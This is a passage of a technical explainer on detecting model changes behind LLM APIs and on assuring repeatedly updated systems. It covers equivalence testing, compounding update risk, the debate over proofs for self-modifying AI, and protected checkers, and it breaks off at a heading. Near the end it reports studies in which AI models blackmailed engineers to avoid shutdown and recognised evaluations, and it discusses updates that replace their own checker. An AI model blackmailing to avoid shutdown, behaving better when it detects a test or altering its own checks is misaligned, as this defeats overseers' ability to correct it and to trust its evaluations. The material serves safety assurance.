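The other 77% of endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness switched off, a model should always pick the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences make the answer switch between them from one request to the next. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

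The team's tool, B3IT, sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. At every check, it sends five of these prompts three times each. Suppose each prompt has two equally likely one-token answers and the requests are independent. An unchanged model then gives the same answer all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, and does so on all five prompts with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. Fifteen one-token answers can therefore be strong evidence of a change.

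On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while the best competing method that needs only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. The team found border inputs on 78% of the 131 live endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had begun answering requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with a different model twice the size. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint, so it doesn't need to search for border inputs.

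### Checking against the claimed model

These methods compare an endpoint's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so they can't detect that a provider was already serving the wrong model when monitoring began. A tester who has the weights of the claimed model can compare the endpoint with that model instead.

Testing is hard because honest providers also differ from one another in their sampling settings, repetition penalties and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for these differences. The tester runs the claimed model locally and computes how surprising each of the endpoint's answers is under it. A provider's settings shift the whole batch of answers, so the method first adjusts for one overall shift and then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest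 endpoints. When a cheaper or older model secretly supplied 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the short-answer trials, model equality testing never caught the main substitutes at that rate once the team had widened its threshold to tolerate honest variation. However, in one setting API-TAIL never detected a 10% share of answers from the previous release of the same model, which is the substitution most like an ordinary update.

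Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness instead. Many systems pick a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and tester start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers and should pick the same token, except when two totals are so close that rounding changes which is higher. In their trials, more than 98% of tokens matched. Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each of the provider's tokens scored below the tester's top choice. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly detect when the provider had stored the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, needed only 2 tokens.

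Even here, someone must decide how much variation to accept as legitimate. For one of the three models, running the same weights in a different software library produced deviations about as large as those from deliberately reducing numerical precision. The team did not count that library's deviations as legitimate, but they acknowledge that this is the user's choice.

A provider can also give a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. This removes the need for statistical testing, but it is still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a proving time of 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a model makes one pass for every token it writes.

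| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The complete files | Today's files with the approved files |
| Attestation | Signed answers from the provider's secure hardware | The running configuration with a recorded one |
| Log-probability tracking | Answers with log-probabilities | The endpoint with its own past |
| B3IT | Answers as text | The endpoint with its own past |
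| API-TAIL | Answers as text, and the claimed model's weights | The endpoint with the claimed model |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the sampling procedure and usually a shared seed | The endpoint with the claimed model |
| Activation-DiFR | The weights, and internal values from the provider | The endpoint with the claimed model |

If the weights are secret and the provider does not cooperate, the hospital can use only log-probability tracking and B3IT. It should start using them on the day of approval, since neither can show afterwards what the endpoint was serving then. Both work only if the provider isn't trying to cheat. A provider who recognises the test prompts can send them to the old model and everything else to the new one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly, which makes such cheating harder but not impossible.

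### When a test finds no difference

A very small p-value is good evidence that the system is not exactly the same, but a large p-value is not evidence that it is. If an update changes one answer in a thousand, a tester who tries 200 random prompts will miss the change completely with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Smaller tests are more likely to miss a change, so a hospital that treated "no significant difference" as approval could approve the system nearly every week by testing only two patients.

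Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because with enough data the hospital would reject every update, including the good ones. A classifier that the provider retrains every week is almost never exactly the same as before, and sensitive tests can detect even a single step of fine-tuning. Showing that two versions are exactly the same requires identical files or a proof about the two networks.

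### Equivalence testing

The hospital can instead claim that two versions differ by less than its tolerance, and high statistical confidence can support that claim. Let Δ be the true difference between the miss rates and δ the tolerance. An *equivalence test* reverses the usual hypotheses:

- null hypothesis: |Δ| ≥ δ (the versions differ by at least the tolerance)
- alternative: |Δ| < δ (they differ by less)

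Weak data now count against the update, because they are not enough to reject the null hypothesis. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the new version is worse by δ or more, and one of the hypothesis that it is better by δ or more. It declares equivalence only if it rejects both. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that running each test at a 5% error rate is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the true difference cannot be beyond both limits at once, so at most one of the two tests can wrongly reject its hypothesis.

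The hospital tolerates a miss rate within 0.5 percentage points of the baseline's. Staff run the baseline and a new version on the same 500 urgent patients' records, and each version misses five. The new version catches three patients the baseline missed but misses three it caught. The observed difference in miss rate is therefore zero, and an ordinary test shows no sign of a change.

If, out of n patients, b are newly missed and c are newly caught, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(b + c)/n, which here is √6/500, or 0.49 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from −0.81 to +0.81 points. That is well past the tolerance, so the hospital cannot declare the versions equivalent, even though their scores are identical.

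How many patients would be enough? If d is the share of patients whose result changes, and the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / δ².

With d at 1% and δ at 0.5 points, n is about 3,430. Halving the tolerance would quadruple n. Suppose the hospital finds 3,500 records. The baseline misses 35 patients and the new version misses 38, with 19 newly missed and 16 newly caught. The difference is 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.17 and an interval from −0.19 to +0.36, which is inside the tolerance. The new version did slightly worse than in the smaller test, but the hospital can now declare equivalence, using a procedure that would wrongly declare it at most 5% of the time.

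The claim applies to patients like those in the sample. Few emergency departments see 3,500 urgent patients in a week, so the hospital will have to use older records. During an outbreak, the patients in those records may not resemble the people now arriving.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied this kind of test to models that developers had compressed to save memory. In 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, most fell into a grey zone, with too little data to show either a difference or equivalence within two points. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a tolerance in advance. (Singh's own tables of required sample sizes are somewhat low. They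 use 0.842 where the formula above has 1.282, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing. Both have to pass, and the chance of that is only 60%.)

Testers must set the tolerance before they see the data, because almost any result will pass if they can choose the tolerance afterwards. A tester could have used the 500-patient test, for example, to claim equivalence within 0.82 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures as bounds, meaning that the data rule out larger differences, and does not call them equivalence. The tolerance also has to suit the decision. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a tolerance of five points to compare eight models within one group, because 30 to 48 points separated that group from another. Five points would be far too wide for a classifier that may miss only 2% of emergencies.

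### Harmless changes and rare harms

A sensitive test will raise alarms over changes that don't matter. Chauvin and colleagues found that the tokens returned by one of the endpoints they monitored changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The likely cause was a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. They suggest using such alarms to decide when to run a fuller and more expensive evaluation. For the hospital, an alarm would justify rerunning the stored patient records, and only a bad result would justify withdrawing the system.

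Averages can miss a real change. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose one token in a hundred at random from the model's top two candidates. On one model, the average deviation did not distinguish this bug from normal variation, but a statistic that gave more weight to rare, large deviations did. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports average and extreme deviations separately for the same reason. Across seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models, neither measure was closely related to scores on a science quiz. But in versions with pronounced extreme deviations, success on long computer tasks fell as the tasks gave the model more chances to go wrong. This link is plausible because one bad step can ruin a long task, but seven versions are too few to establish it.

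The hospital's equivalence test has this weakness too. Suppose one urgent patient in 500 has a rare condition that the baseline always caught and the new version always misses. Among 3,500 patients, about seven would have it. If nothing else changes, the miss rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.08 to 0.32. That is well within the tolerance, so the new version passes.

If doctors already worry about that condition, they can test for it separately. If the classifier correctly marks all 59 of 59 randomly chosen records of patients who have it, they can be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 5% of such records. This works only for conditions somebody has thought to list.

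## Limiting the risk over a long series of updates

An equivalence test that wrongly passes an update at most 5% of the time may be good enough for one update. But the triage provider sends a new version every Monday, and the chance of having wrongly accepted at least one grows with each acceptance.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each update has a probability p of causing a failure, such as putting an unsafe version into use. Suppose also that the updates are independent, so that past successes neither raise nor lower the chance of the next failure. One update goes well with probability 1 − p, and n updates in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

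1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the earlier example of a good retraining process, 100 of every 1,000 candidate versions were unsafe, and about one of those 100 passed the 228-patient test, so p is about 0.001 per candidate. Ten years of weekly updates is 520 updates, and the chance that at least one unsafe version passes is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 41%. When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the result depends almost entirely on np. A billion updates with a one-in-a-billion risk each therefore give a chance of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

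A rougher bound holds even if the failures aren't independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so 520 updates with a risk of 0.001 each carry a total risk of at most 52%. A hospital that wants to keep the total to at most 1% can allow each update a risk of 0.01/520, or about one in 52,000. The 1% is its error budget, the total probability of a wrong acceptance it allows over the whole series.

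How much a single failure matters depends on whether anyone can undo it. The provider replaces each version after a week, so the expected number of unsafe weeks in ten years is 520 × 0.001, or about 0.5. An unsafe version is bad for the patients who arrive that week, but the next version may be safe. If a system modifies itself, however, one bad update can damage the part that judges all later updates.

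### Yudkowsky's argument for proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced a draft paper on "tiling" agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). These agents approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with the same goals. He was thinking of systems that might modify themselves a billion times, and he wanted the total probability of catastrophe to have no significant "conditionally independent" part on each self-modification. This means that if everything has gone well so far, the next modification should not bring a significant new chance of disaster, because even tiny new chances eventually add up to near certainty.

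Yudkowsky concluded that average scores on test problems are the wrong evidence for judging changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals. He thought proofs were more promising because they are as strong as their axioms, and because the early modifications would happen inside a computer chip, where behaviour is highly predictable.

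Let q be the probability that something all the proofs rely on is wrong, such as an axiom, the program that checks the proofs, or the assumption that the hardware works as described. If all of these are right, no proved update violates its specification, so the chance of any violation is at most q, however many updates there are. If q is 1%, the risk over a billion proved updates is at most 1%, compared with 63% if each update carried an independent one-in-a-billion risk.

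This works only while the assumptions stay the same. The earlier proof about severity scores assumes that the hospital's software computes the stated sum. If engineers rewrite that software every week, each rewrite could make the assumption false, and the risk accumulates again. Nobody has a good figure for q, either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects data on how often a property that has been "proved" turns out to be false.

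Yudkowsky did not present proof as a route to absolute safety, and he described the paper as very far from how a realistic AI would work. The paper used a simplified setting to find out what goes wrong. One such problem is the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a system has in trusting its successor's proofs.

### Steinhardt's answer

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, commented on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that he doubted an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or that it could. Steinhardt pointed out that almost any learning is a kind of self-modification.

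Yudkowsky asked what statistical test could show a failure probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Even that many examples would help only if they came from exactly the conditions in which the system would run. Steinhardt replied that the answer depends on the guarantee. Far fewer samples are enough to show with that much confidence that two averages differ by at most 0.01, as long as the samples do not depend too much on one another.

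Both were right, but about different quantities. Suppose a tester runs two versions on the same n random cases and gives each version a score between 0 and 1 on every case. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, says that the measured difference between the averages is wrong by 0.01 or more with probability at most

2e^(−0.01² × n/2).

This falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at about 4.6 million cases, and each further factor of ten in confidence takes only about 46,000 more. But the claim is only that the averages are close. A new version that works perfectly on 99.5% of cases and causes a disaster on the rest could still have an average within 0.01 of a perfect predecessor's. Steinhardt's kind of guarantee therefore suits the hospital's 2% requirement, which concerns an average, but not a requirement that a disaster never happen.

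Yudkowsky was willing to accept a statistical guarantee with a tiny probability of failure if its assumptions were true, but he expected the assumptions to be the problem. If a method requires every case to come from the same distribution, any change in the system's surroundings breaks the guarantee. Steinhardt answered that not all statistical tests need that assumption, and suggested martingales for controlling risk over a very long series of updates.

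### The martingale bound

A *martingale* is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals the current value. In a *submartingale*, the expected next value is at least the current one.

Benja Fallenstein, another participant, restated Steinhardt's suggestion with a story about a civilisation that wants to survive forever. Let X be the share of the universe's resources that it controls, from 0 to 1. If X ever falls to 0, it stays there. For an AI system, X would instead be some measure of quality that reaches 0 exactly when there is a catastrophe. Now suppose the civilisation finds a strategy under which X is a submartingale. Then after n steps

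X₀ ≤ E[Xₙ] ≤ P(Xₙ > 0).

The first inequality holds because the expected value never falls. The second holds because X is at most 1 and adds nothing to the expected value when it is 0. The chance of surviving n steps is therefore at least X₀. This is true for every n, so the chance of never reaching 0 is also at least X₀. A civilisation that starts with 99% of the resources has at least a 99% chance of lasting forever, even if it takes some risk at many of the steps.

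That does not escape the compounding formula. Suppose X starts at 0.99 and each update either destroys the system, with probability 0.001, or raises X. To keep the expected value from falling, a successful update must raise X to at least X/0.999. After ten successes X must be at least 0.99995, and an eleventh would have to raise it above 1, which is impossible. The condition therefore allows only ten such updates, and a system can go on updating only if its risks shrink.

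Fallenstein objected that this mostly restated the problem, because everybody already wanted a positive probability of never failing and the submartingale condition does not show how to get one. Suppose X is the probability, given everything known so far, that no catastrophe will ever happen. Then X is always a martingale, and the bound reduces to the trivial statement that the chance of never failing is at least the chance of never failing. The bound is informative only if X can be measured without already knowing the long-run risk, and nobody in the discussion proposed such an X.

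Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can be useful, and that one could imagine a rule that lets a system take a risk only if it expects to gain information that will lower later risks by at least as much. Yudkowsky still did not see where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes, using careful human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to fail or to realise that it could not be sure enough and stop well short of a billion changes. The only way Fallenstein knew to be sure enough about most of the changes was formally verified proof.

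### Risks that shrink, share a cause or get corrected

Another commenter noted that an endless series of risks can have a small total. If the failure probabilities are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to about 0.011, so the chance of any failure stays below 1.2% forever. The probabilities have to fall fast enough for this to work. If update number k has a risk of 0.01/k², the total never exceeds 1.7%. If the risk is 0.01/k, the total grows without limit, though so slowly that the chance of at least one failure in a billion updates is only about 19%.

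Someone then asked why the risks would shrink unless people or other systems kept solving problems for the self-modifying one. The triage provider's risks might shrink because its engineers could get better at retraining. The engineers would still have to show that the risk had fallen, and the smaller the risk, the more evidence they would need.

Failures can also share a cause. In another discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, a commenter pointed out that a flaw in how a system modifies itself either exists and keeps causing trouble or doesn't exist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the provider's retraining process has a flaw that spoils one update in ten, and that otherwise no update ever fails. The average risk per update is 0.001, as before, but the chance of at least one failure in 520 updates is now 1% instead of 41%. Ten good updates would lower the probability that the flaw exists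 from 1% to 0.35%. A flaw that causes fewer failures is much harder to rule out. After 520 good updates, the probability of a flaw that spoils only one update in 10,000 would fall only from 1% to 0.95%.

Shared causes help here because a series of updates fails if any one of them fails, so it is better for failures to happen together. They hurt backup systems, which fail only when several parts fail together. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft computer that runs three separately written programs and takes a majority vote. If each program fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the vote may protect against very little. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by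 Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, suppose a hospital runs two tests on each update, and each test has a 1% chance of passing an unsafe version. The hospital can't assume that both will pass it only once in 10,000 times, because they may well miss the same fault if they use the same old records.

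Another reply to Yudkowsky was that mistakes need not last, because a later version of a system might find a bug that its designers missed. Others answered that this fails if the bug is in the part that decides what to change, since the system may then misidentify bugs and add more of them. They also argued that repeated repairs might well improve a system's general competence, but nothing obvious would restore its original goal if it had acquired a different one.

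This objection is much weaker for the triage classifier than for a system that judges itself. The hospital's staff can see which patients turned out to need urgent treatment, whatever the classifier predicted. As long as no update can alter their records, they can notice a bad version and go back to an earlier one.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

The compounding formula is only as good as the value of p that goes into it. Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. To find the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, set the chance of such a clean run equal to 5%:

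(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. As with the 228-patient test, any higher failure rate would make a run without failures less likely. Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no failures. One failure in the same number of trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Suppose the hospital sees 20 urgent patients a day and tests the classifier only on new arrivals:

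| Miss rate to rule out | Urgent patients needed, with no misses | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | about a week |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | 411 years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 411,000 years |

These figures are for one version. An estimate of the risk per update from the provider's record has to count each update as a single trial. After ten years of weekly updates without a failure, the upper bound on p is 3/520, or about 0.6%. Supporting the figure of 0.001 that gave the 41% risk would take 3,000 weeks, or nearly 58 years, without a failure.

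Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

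They also examine a shortcut in which engineers record how reliability improves as they fix bugs, then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes. But by then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

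Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times the estimated mean. Common bugs show up early, and each later repair removes a rarer one, so it improves the program less. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

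They show that if an assessor starts with no useful information and a program has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. For example, a program that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. The same reasoning applies to updates. After 520 safe updates, the same assessor should put the chance that the next 520 will all be safe at 521/1,041, or almost exactly one half.

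Strong prior information can improve these odds, but the assessor needs a basis for it. After 1,000 hours of testing, an assessor can claim a median of a million hours until failure only by, in effect, believing it before the testing starts. Proof is one possible source of such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in principle, but thought that proofs could give practically complete assurance only for small, well-understood problems, and in 1993 they knew of no examples.

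Faster computers have since made very long tests cheaper. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini said that this moved the doubt to the software that runs the tests and the method for deciding whether each answer is right. If the hospital's records wrongly label one urgent patient in 1,000, no number of records can demonstrate a miss rate of one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much somebody is willing to spend.

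### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

With weekly updates, no version collects more than a week of real use. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems, a record of past use counts only if the system and the conditions of use are identical, so the hospital cannot count last year's good record towards this week's version.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it reasonable to call this too harsh, because a small change seldom ruins a system and so the old evidence is still relevant. It is hard to say how relevant. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do. They thought the only way to be confident in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards and see no failure from it.

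Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor can claim from a belief that the new system is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that the replacement is at least as good. In the worst case consistent with this, the new system fails at the old rate with probability 0.9 and fails every time with probability 0.1. Its expected failure rate is then

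0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

a hundred times worse than the old one. A little doubt about the change outweighs the whole of the old record.

A few successful tests rule out the worst possibilities. In a similar case, where the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse, ten successful tests bring the worst-case expected rate down to 0.005, and a thousand bring it to 0.00104. More tests can't bring it below 0.001, because the assessor's beliefs about the old system don't support a lower figure. To go lower, the assessor needs some reason to think that the old system might never fail. If the assessor is 50% sure of that, 10,000 successful tests lower the worst case to 0.000037. A proof that a program meets its specification could provide grounds for such a belief.

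Littlewood and colleagues also warn that it is optimistic to start with the same beliefs about a new system as about the old one and then update them with new tests. This is true even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one, which makes the method look cautious.

For example, suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100. If the assessor gives the new system the same two possibilities, 1,000 successful tests all but eliminate the worse one, and the expected failure rate drops to 0.0001. But suppose the new system is better where the old one was bad, with a failure rate of one in 1,000 instead of one in 100. It is still certainly no worse than the old system, but at that rate it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the tests can't eliminate that possibility. The expected failure rate after the tests is then 0.00036, more than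 three times as high, because the improvement made the fault harder to detect without removing it.

The best case is a change whose structure proves that it cannot add failures. Salako and colleagues give the example of a second, independent safety monitor that can also trigger the protective action. Every case in which the new arrangement fails is one in which the old one would have failed too. Suppose the triage provider leaves its classifier alone and adds a rule that every patient with a very low oxygen level is high priority. The new version can't miss an urgent patient whom the old one caught. Its miss rate is therefore no higher for any mix of patients, and every past test that the old version passed still counts. (It may raise more false alarms, so the proof does not cover every requirement, and Salako and colleagues would keep a little doubt about whether the extra part really leaves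 the old one undisturbed.)

Ordinary retraining gives no such proof, because it can alter every weight. The hospital also can't rely on a long history of small improvements. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers build trust from such a history by leaving each new design in use long enough to produce a convincing record, but a version that lasts only a week doesn't have time to produce one. They also cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

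### When use differs from testing

The 3/n rule gives the failure rate on cases like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, because the two give it different work. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) extends the point to language models.

Suppose a fraction r of real cases are of a kind that never appeared in testing. In the worst case the system fails on all of them, and the bound on its failure rate becomes

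(1 − r) × 3/n + r.

If r, the share of use that the tests leave out, is one in 1,000, three million successful tests can't show a failure rate below one in 1,000. To support a claim of one in a million, the tester has to know that the tests leave out less than a millionth of what will happen in use. The tester doesn't always have to assume that the tests are statistically independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds without that assumption.

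The gap can also widen because developers train on the test. Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this out of older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training on good responses to similar dilemmas lowered the blackmail rate on one test from 22% to 15%, or to 3% if the responses also included ethical reasoning. Training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own looks much less like the test, but about 3 million tokens of it improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. Training directly on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate audits, so anybody who had seen only the test score would have thought the model safer in general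 than the audits showed.

The triage provider could accidentally make the same mistake. If it reuses the same 3,500 records every week and adjusts the classifier until it passes, the classifier will gradually fit those records, and passing will become weaker evidence of how well it works for new patients.

Unlike a triage classifier, a language model can sometimes tell a test from real use, which makes its test results harder to interpret. Suppose a new version of a model misbehaves less often than its predecessor in a simulated scenario, but also writes more often that it is being tested. The lower rate alone does not show whether the new version is safer or only behaves better when it recognises a test.

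Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. According to a summary by monkfrom.earth, it found that Claude was aware of being evaluated on about 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. The model rarely mentioned this in its written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises are not a sample of its ordinary behaviour, and adding more of them does not help. The loss is small if recognition is rare and unrelated to danger. Discarding 26% of three million tests, for example, raises the bound only from 1 to about 1.35 in a million. The loss could be far larger if the model mainly recognises the dangerous scenarios, which the tester needs most.

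For the triage classifier, the hospital can avoid most of these problems by running each new version silently on arriving patients before anybody relies on it. These patients are real and current, and the provider has not trained on them. But at 20 urgent patients a day, the hospital sees only 140 in the week before the next version arrives. Showing a miss rate below 2% with 95% confidence takes 149, even if the classifier misses none of them.

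## Writing a proof obligation for a system that changes

The hospital sees too few patients in a week to test the 2% requirement, but it can check the rule about severity scores in a second because that proof depends only on the sign of one weight. To rely on such a proof every Monday for years, the hospital needs a *proof obligation*, a precise claim that somebody must prove from listed assumptions before the hospital accepts an update.

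### The form of the argument

Let v₀ be the baseline, vₙ the version in use after n accepted updates, and S(v) the claim that version v satisfies the specification. The *acceptance gate* is the procedure that lets an update through only if the required proof or evidence is present. The argument has two parts:

- S(v₀) is true.
- If S(vₙ) is true and the gate accepts vₙ₊₁, then S(vₙ₊₁) is true.

By induction, S(vₙ) is then true for every n. The baseline satisfies the specification, so the first accepted update does too, then the second, and so on. If the gate refuses an update, vₙ stays in use.

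Tolerances don't behave this way, because small changes add up. A tolerance such as "no score has moved by more than 0.01 since last week" compares two versions, whereas S describes a single version and so can carry over from each version to the next without weakening.

The provider can prove the second part directly, by showing that the new version satisfies S whatever the old one did. Or it can show that the change is of a kind that can't break S, like the added rule for patients with very low oxygen levels.

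### What the hospital has to write down

| Item | For the triage classifier |
|---|---|
| Version | One hash covering the weights, the threshold and the scoring code |
| Specification | Raising the severity score x₁, with everything else about the patient unchanged, never turns a high priority into a low one |
| Permitted updates | New values for the weights and the threshold, with the same inputs and the same formula |
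| Assumptions about the environment | The computer evaluates the formula as written, adding the terms in the same order for every patient; a higher recorded score means a sicker patient |
| Checker | A program on the hospital's own machine that reads w₁ and accepts if w₁ ≥ 0 |
| If there is no proof | The predecessor stays in use for up to a week while staff investigate; after that, nurses set priorities without the classifier |

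If w₁ ≥ 0, a higher severity score can't lower the patient's total, so the specification holds. The baseline has w₁ ≥ 0, and the gate accepts a new version only if it does too, so the baseline and every accepted version satisfy the specification. This remains true with rounding, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, as long as the computer always adds the terms in the same order.

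The list of permitted updates is easy to leave out, but the proof fails without it. Suppose w₁ is 1 and the provider adds a new input with a weight of −2. This input equals the severity score for patients over 70 and zero for everyone else. The checker still accepts the system because w₁ is still 1. But for a patient over 70, each extra point of severity now lowers the total by 1 (1 − 2 = −1), so a patient who gets sicker can lose a high priority.

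The hospital also has to install exactly the file it checked, so it should compare the hash again at installation. If the proof concerns a change to the predecessor, it has to name the predecessor too. A proof that a package catches everyone version 12 caught is no use if version 13 is already running. *Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) builds both precautions into a gate for an AI system that human teachers are still training. The gate refuses any proposal that names an out-of-date version, and it repeats every check when a change takes effect.

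### Keeping the checker out of reach

The induction works only if every update must pass the same gate. Suppose the provider's packages can also replace the checking program. In week seven the new version has w₁ = 0.3 and passes, but its package installs a checker that accepts any w₁ above −1. In week eight w₁ is −0.2, and the new checker accepts it. Every update has passed the gate in force at the time, but the classifier now violates its specification.

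The checker therefore belongs in a *protected verification layer*, which holds the checker, test data and records that an update may not alter. The hospital could keep this layer on its own machine and accept only a list of numbers from the provider, never a program. In the system Drechsler and Plump describe, teachers can change the learner's preferences, but nothing the learner does can change the gate that approves those changes. They prove, partly by induction, six *invariants*, which are claims that stay true after every step. One is that the policy changes only through a teacher whose identity and source of information are confirmed. All six proofs assume that an attacker can't modify the gate, so somebody has to secure it by other means.

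Checkers sometimes need repairs, and these repairs call for a separate procedure with its own approval. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest formal rules for changing the rules, such as a precisely defined vote.

They also explain why the protected part can be small. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. One program that checks proofs in the Metamath system, which can express all of mainstream mathematics, has only 300 lines. In *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s, a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote the program or the proof.

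### Duties that begin before an update and end after it

Some specifications require something to happen later, and an update can arrive before it does. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) studies rules of this kind, such as a requirement that staff document an intervention within a set time after a low-oxygen alert. In the paper's setup, an AI system proposes revisions to the rules as conditions change, and a separate program decides which proposals take effect.

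Suppose staff must respond to an alert within 5 minutes. An alert sounds at 10:00, a revision at 10:04 raises the limit to 15 minutes, and staff respond at 10:12. They were late under the rule in force when the alert sounded, but on time under the rule in force when they responded. If the newest rule always applied, a system could erase its own failures by relaxing a rule before they came to light. Applying the newest rule can also turn a correct response into a failure. In Lanotte's counterexample, the rule requires a certain response one time unit after an event, and the response comes on time. A revision at that moment requires a different response, so the original response now counts as a failure.

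Lanotte therefore ties each duty to the version of the rule under which it arose, so no later revision can change whether the duty was met. In a proof obligation, the specification needs its own version number, and the hospital has to keep each old rule until the last duty under it has ended.

The same framework protects part of each rule from revision. A rule applies if either a fixed trigger or an adjustable one occurs, and staff satisfy it only if they give both the fixed response and the adjustable one. Staff must therefore always give at least the original response to the original alerts, however many times the rule is revised and however bad the AI system's proposals are. The time limit can change, but only within a range the designers set. Showing that staff will actually respond still requires data. If the designers fix too much of a rule, they prevent useful revisions.

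### Unknown and contradictory results

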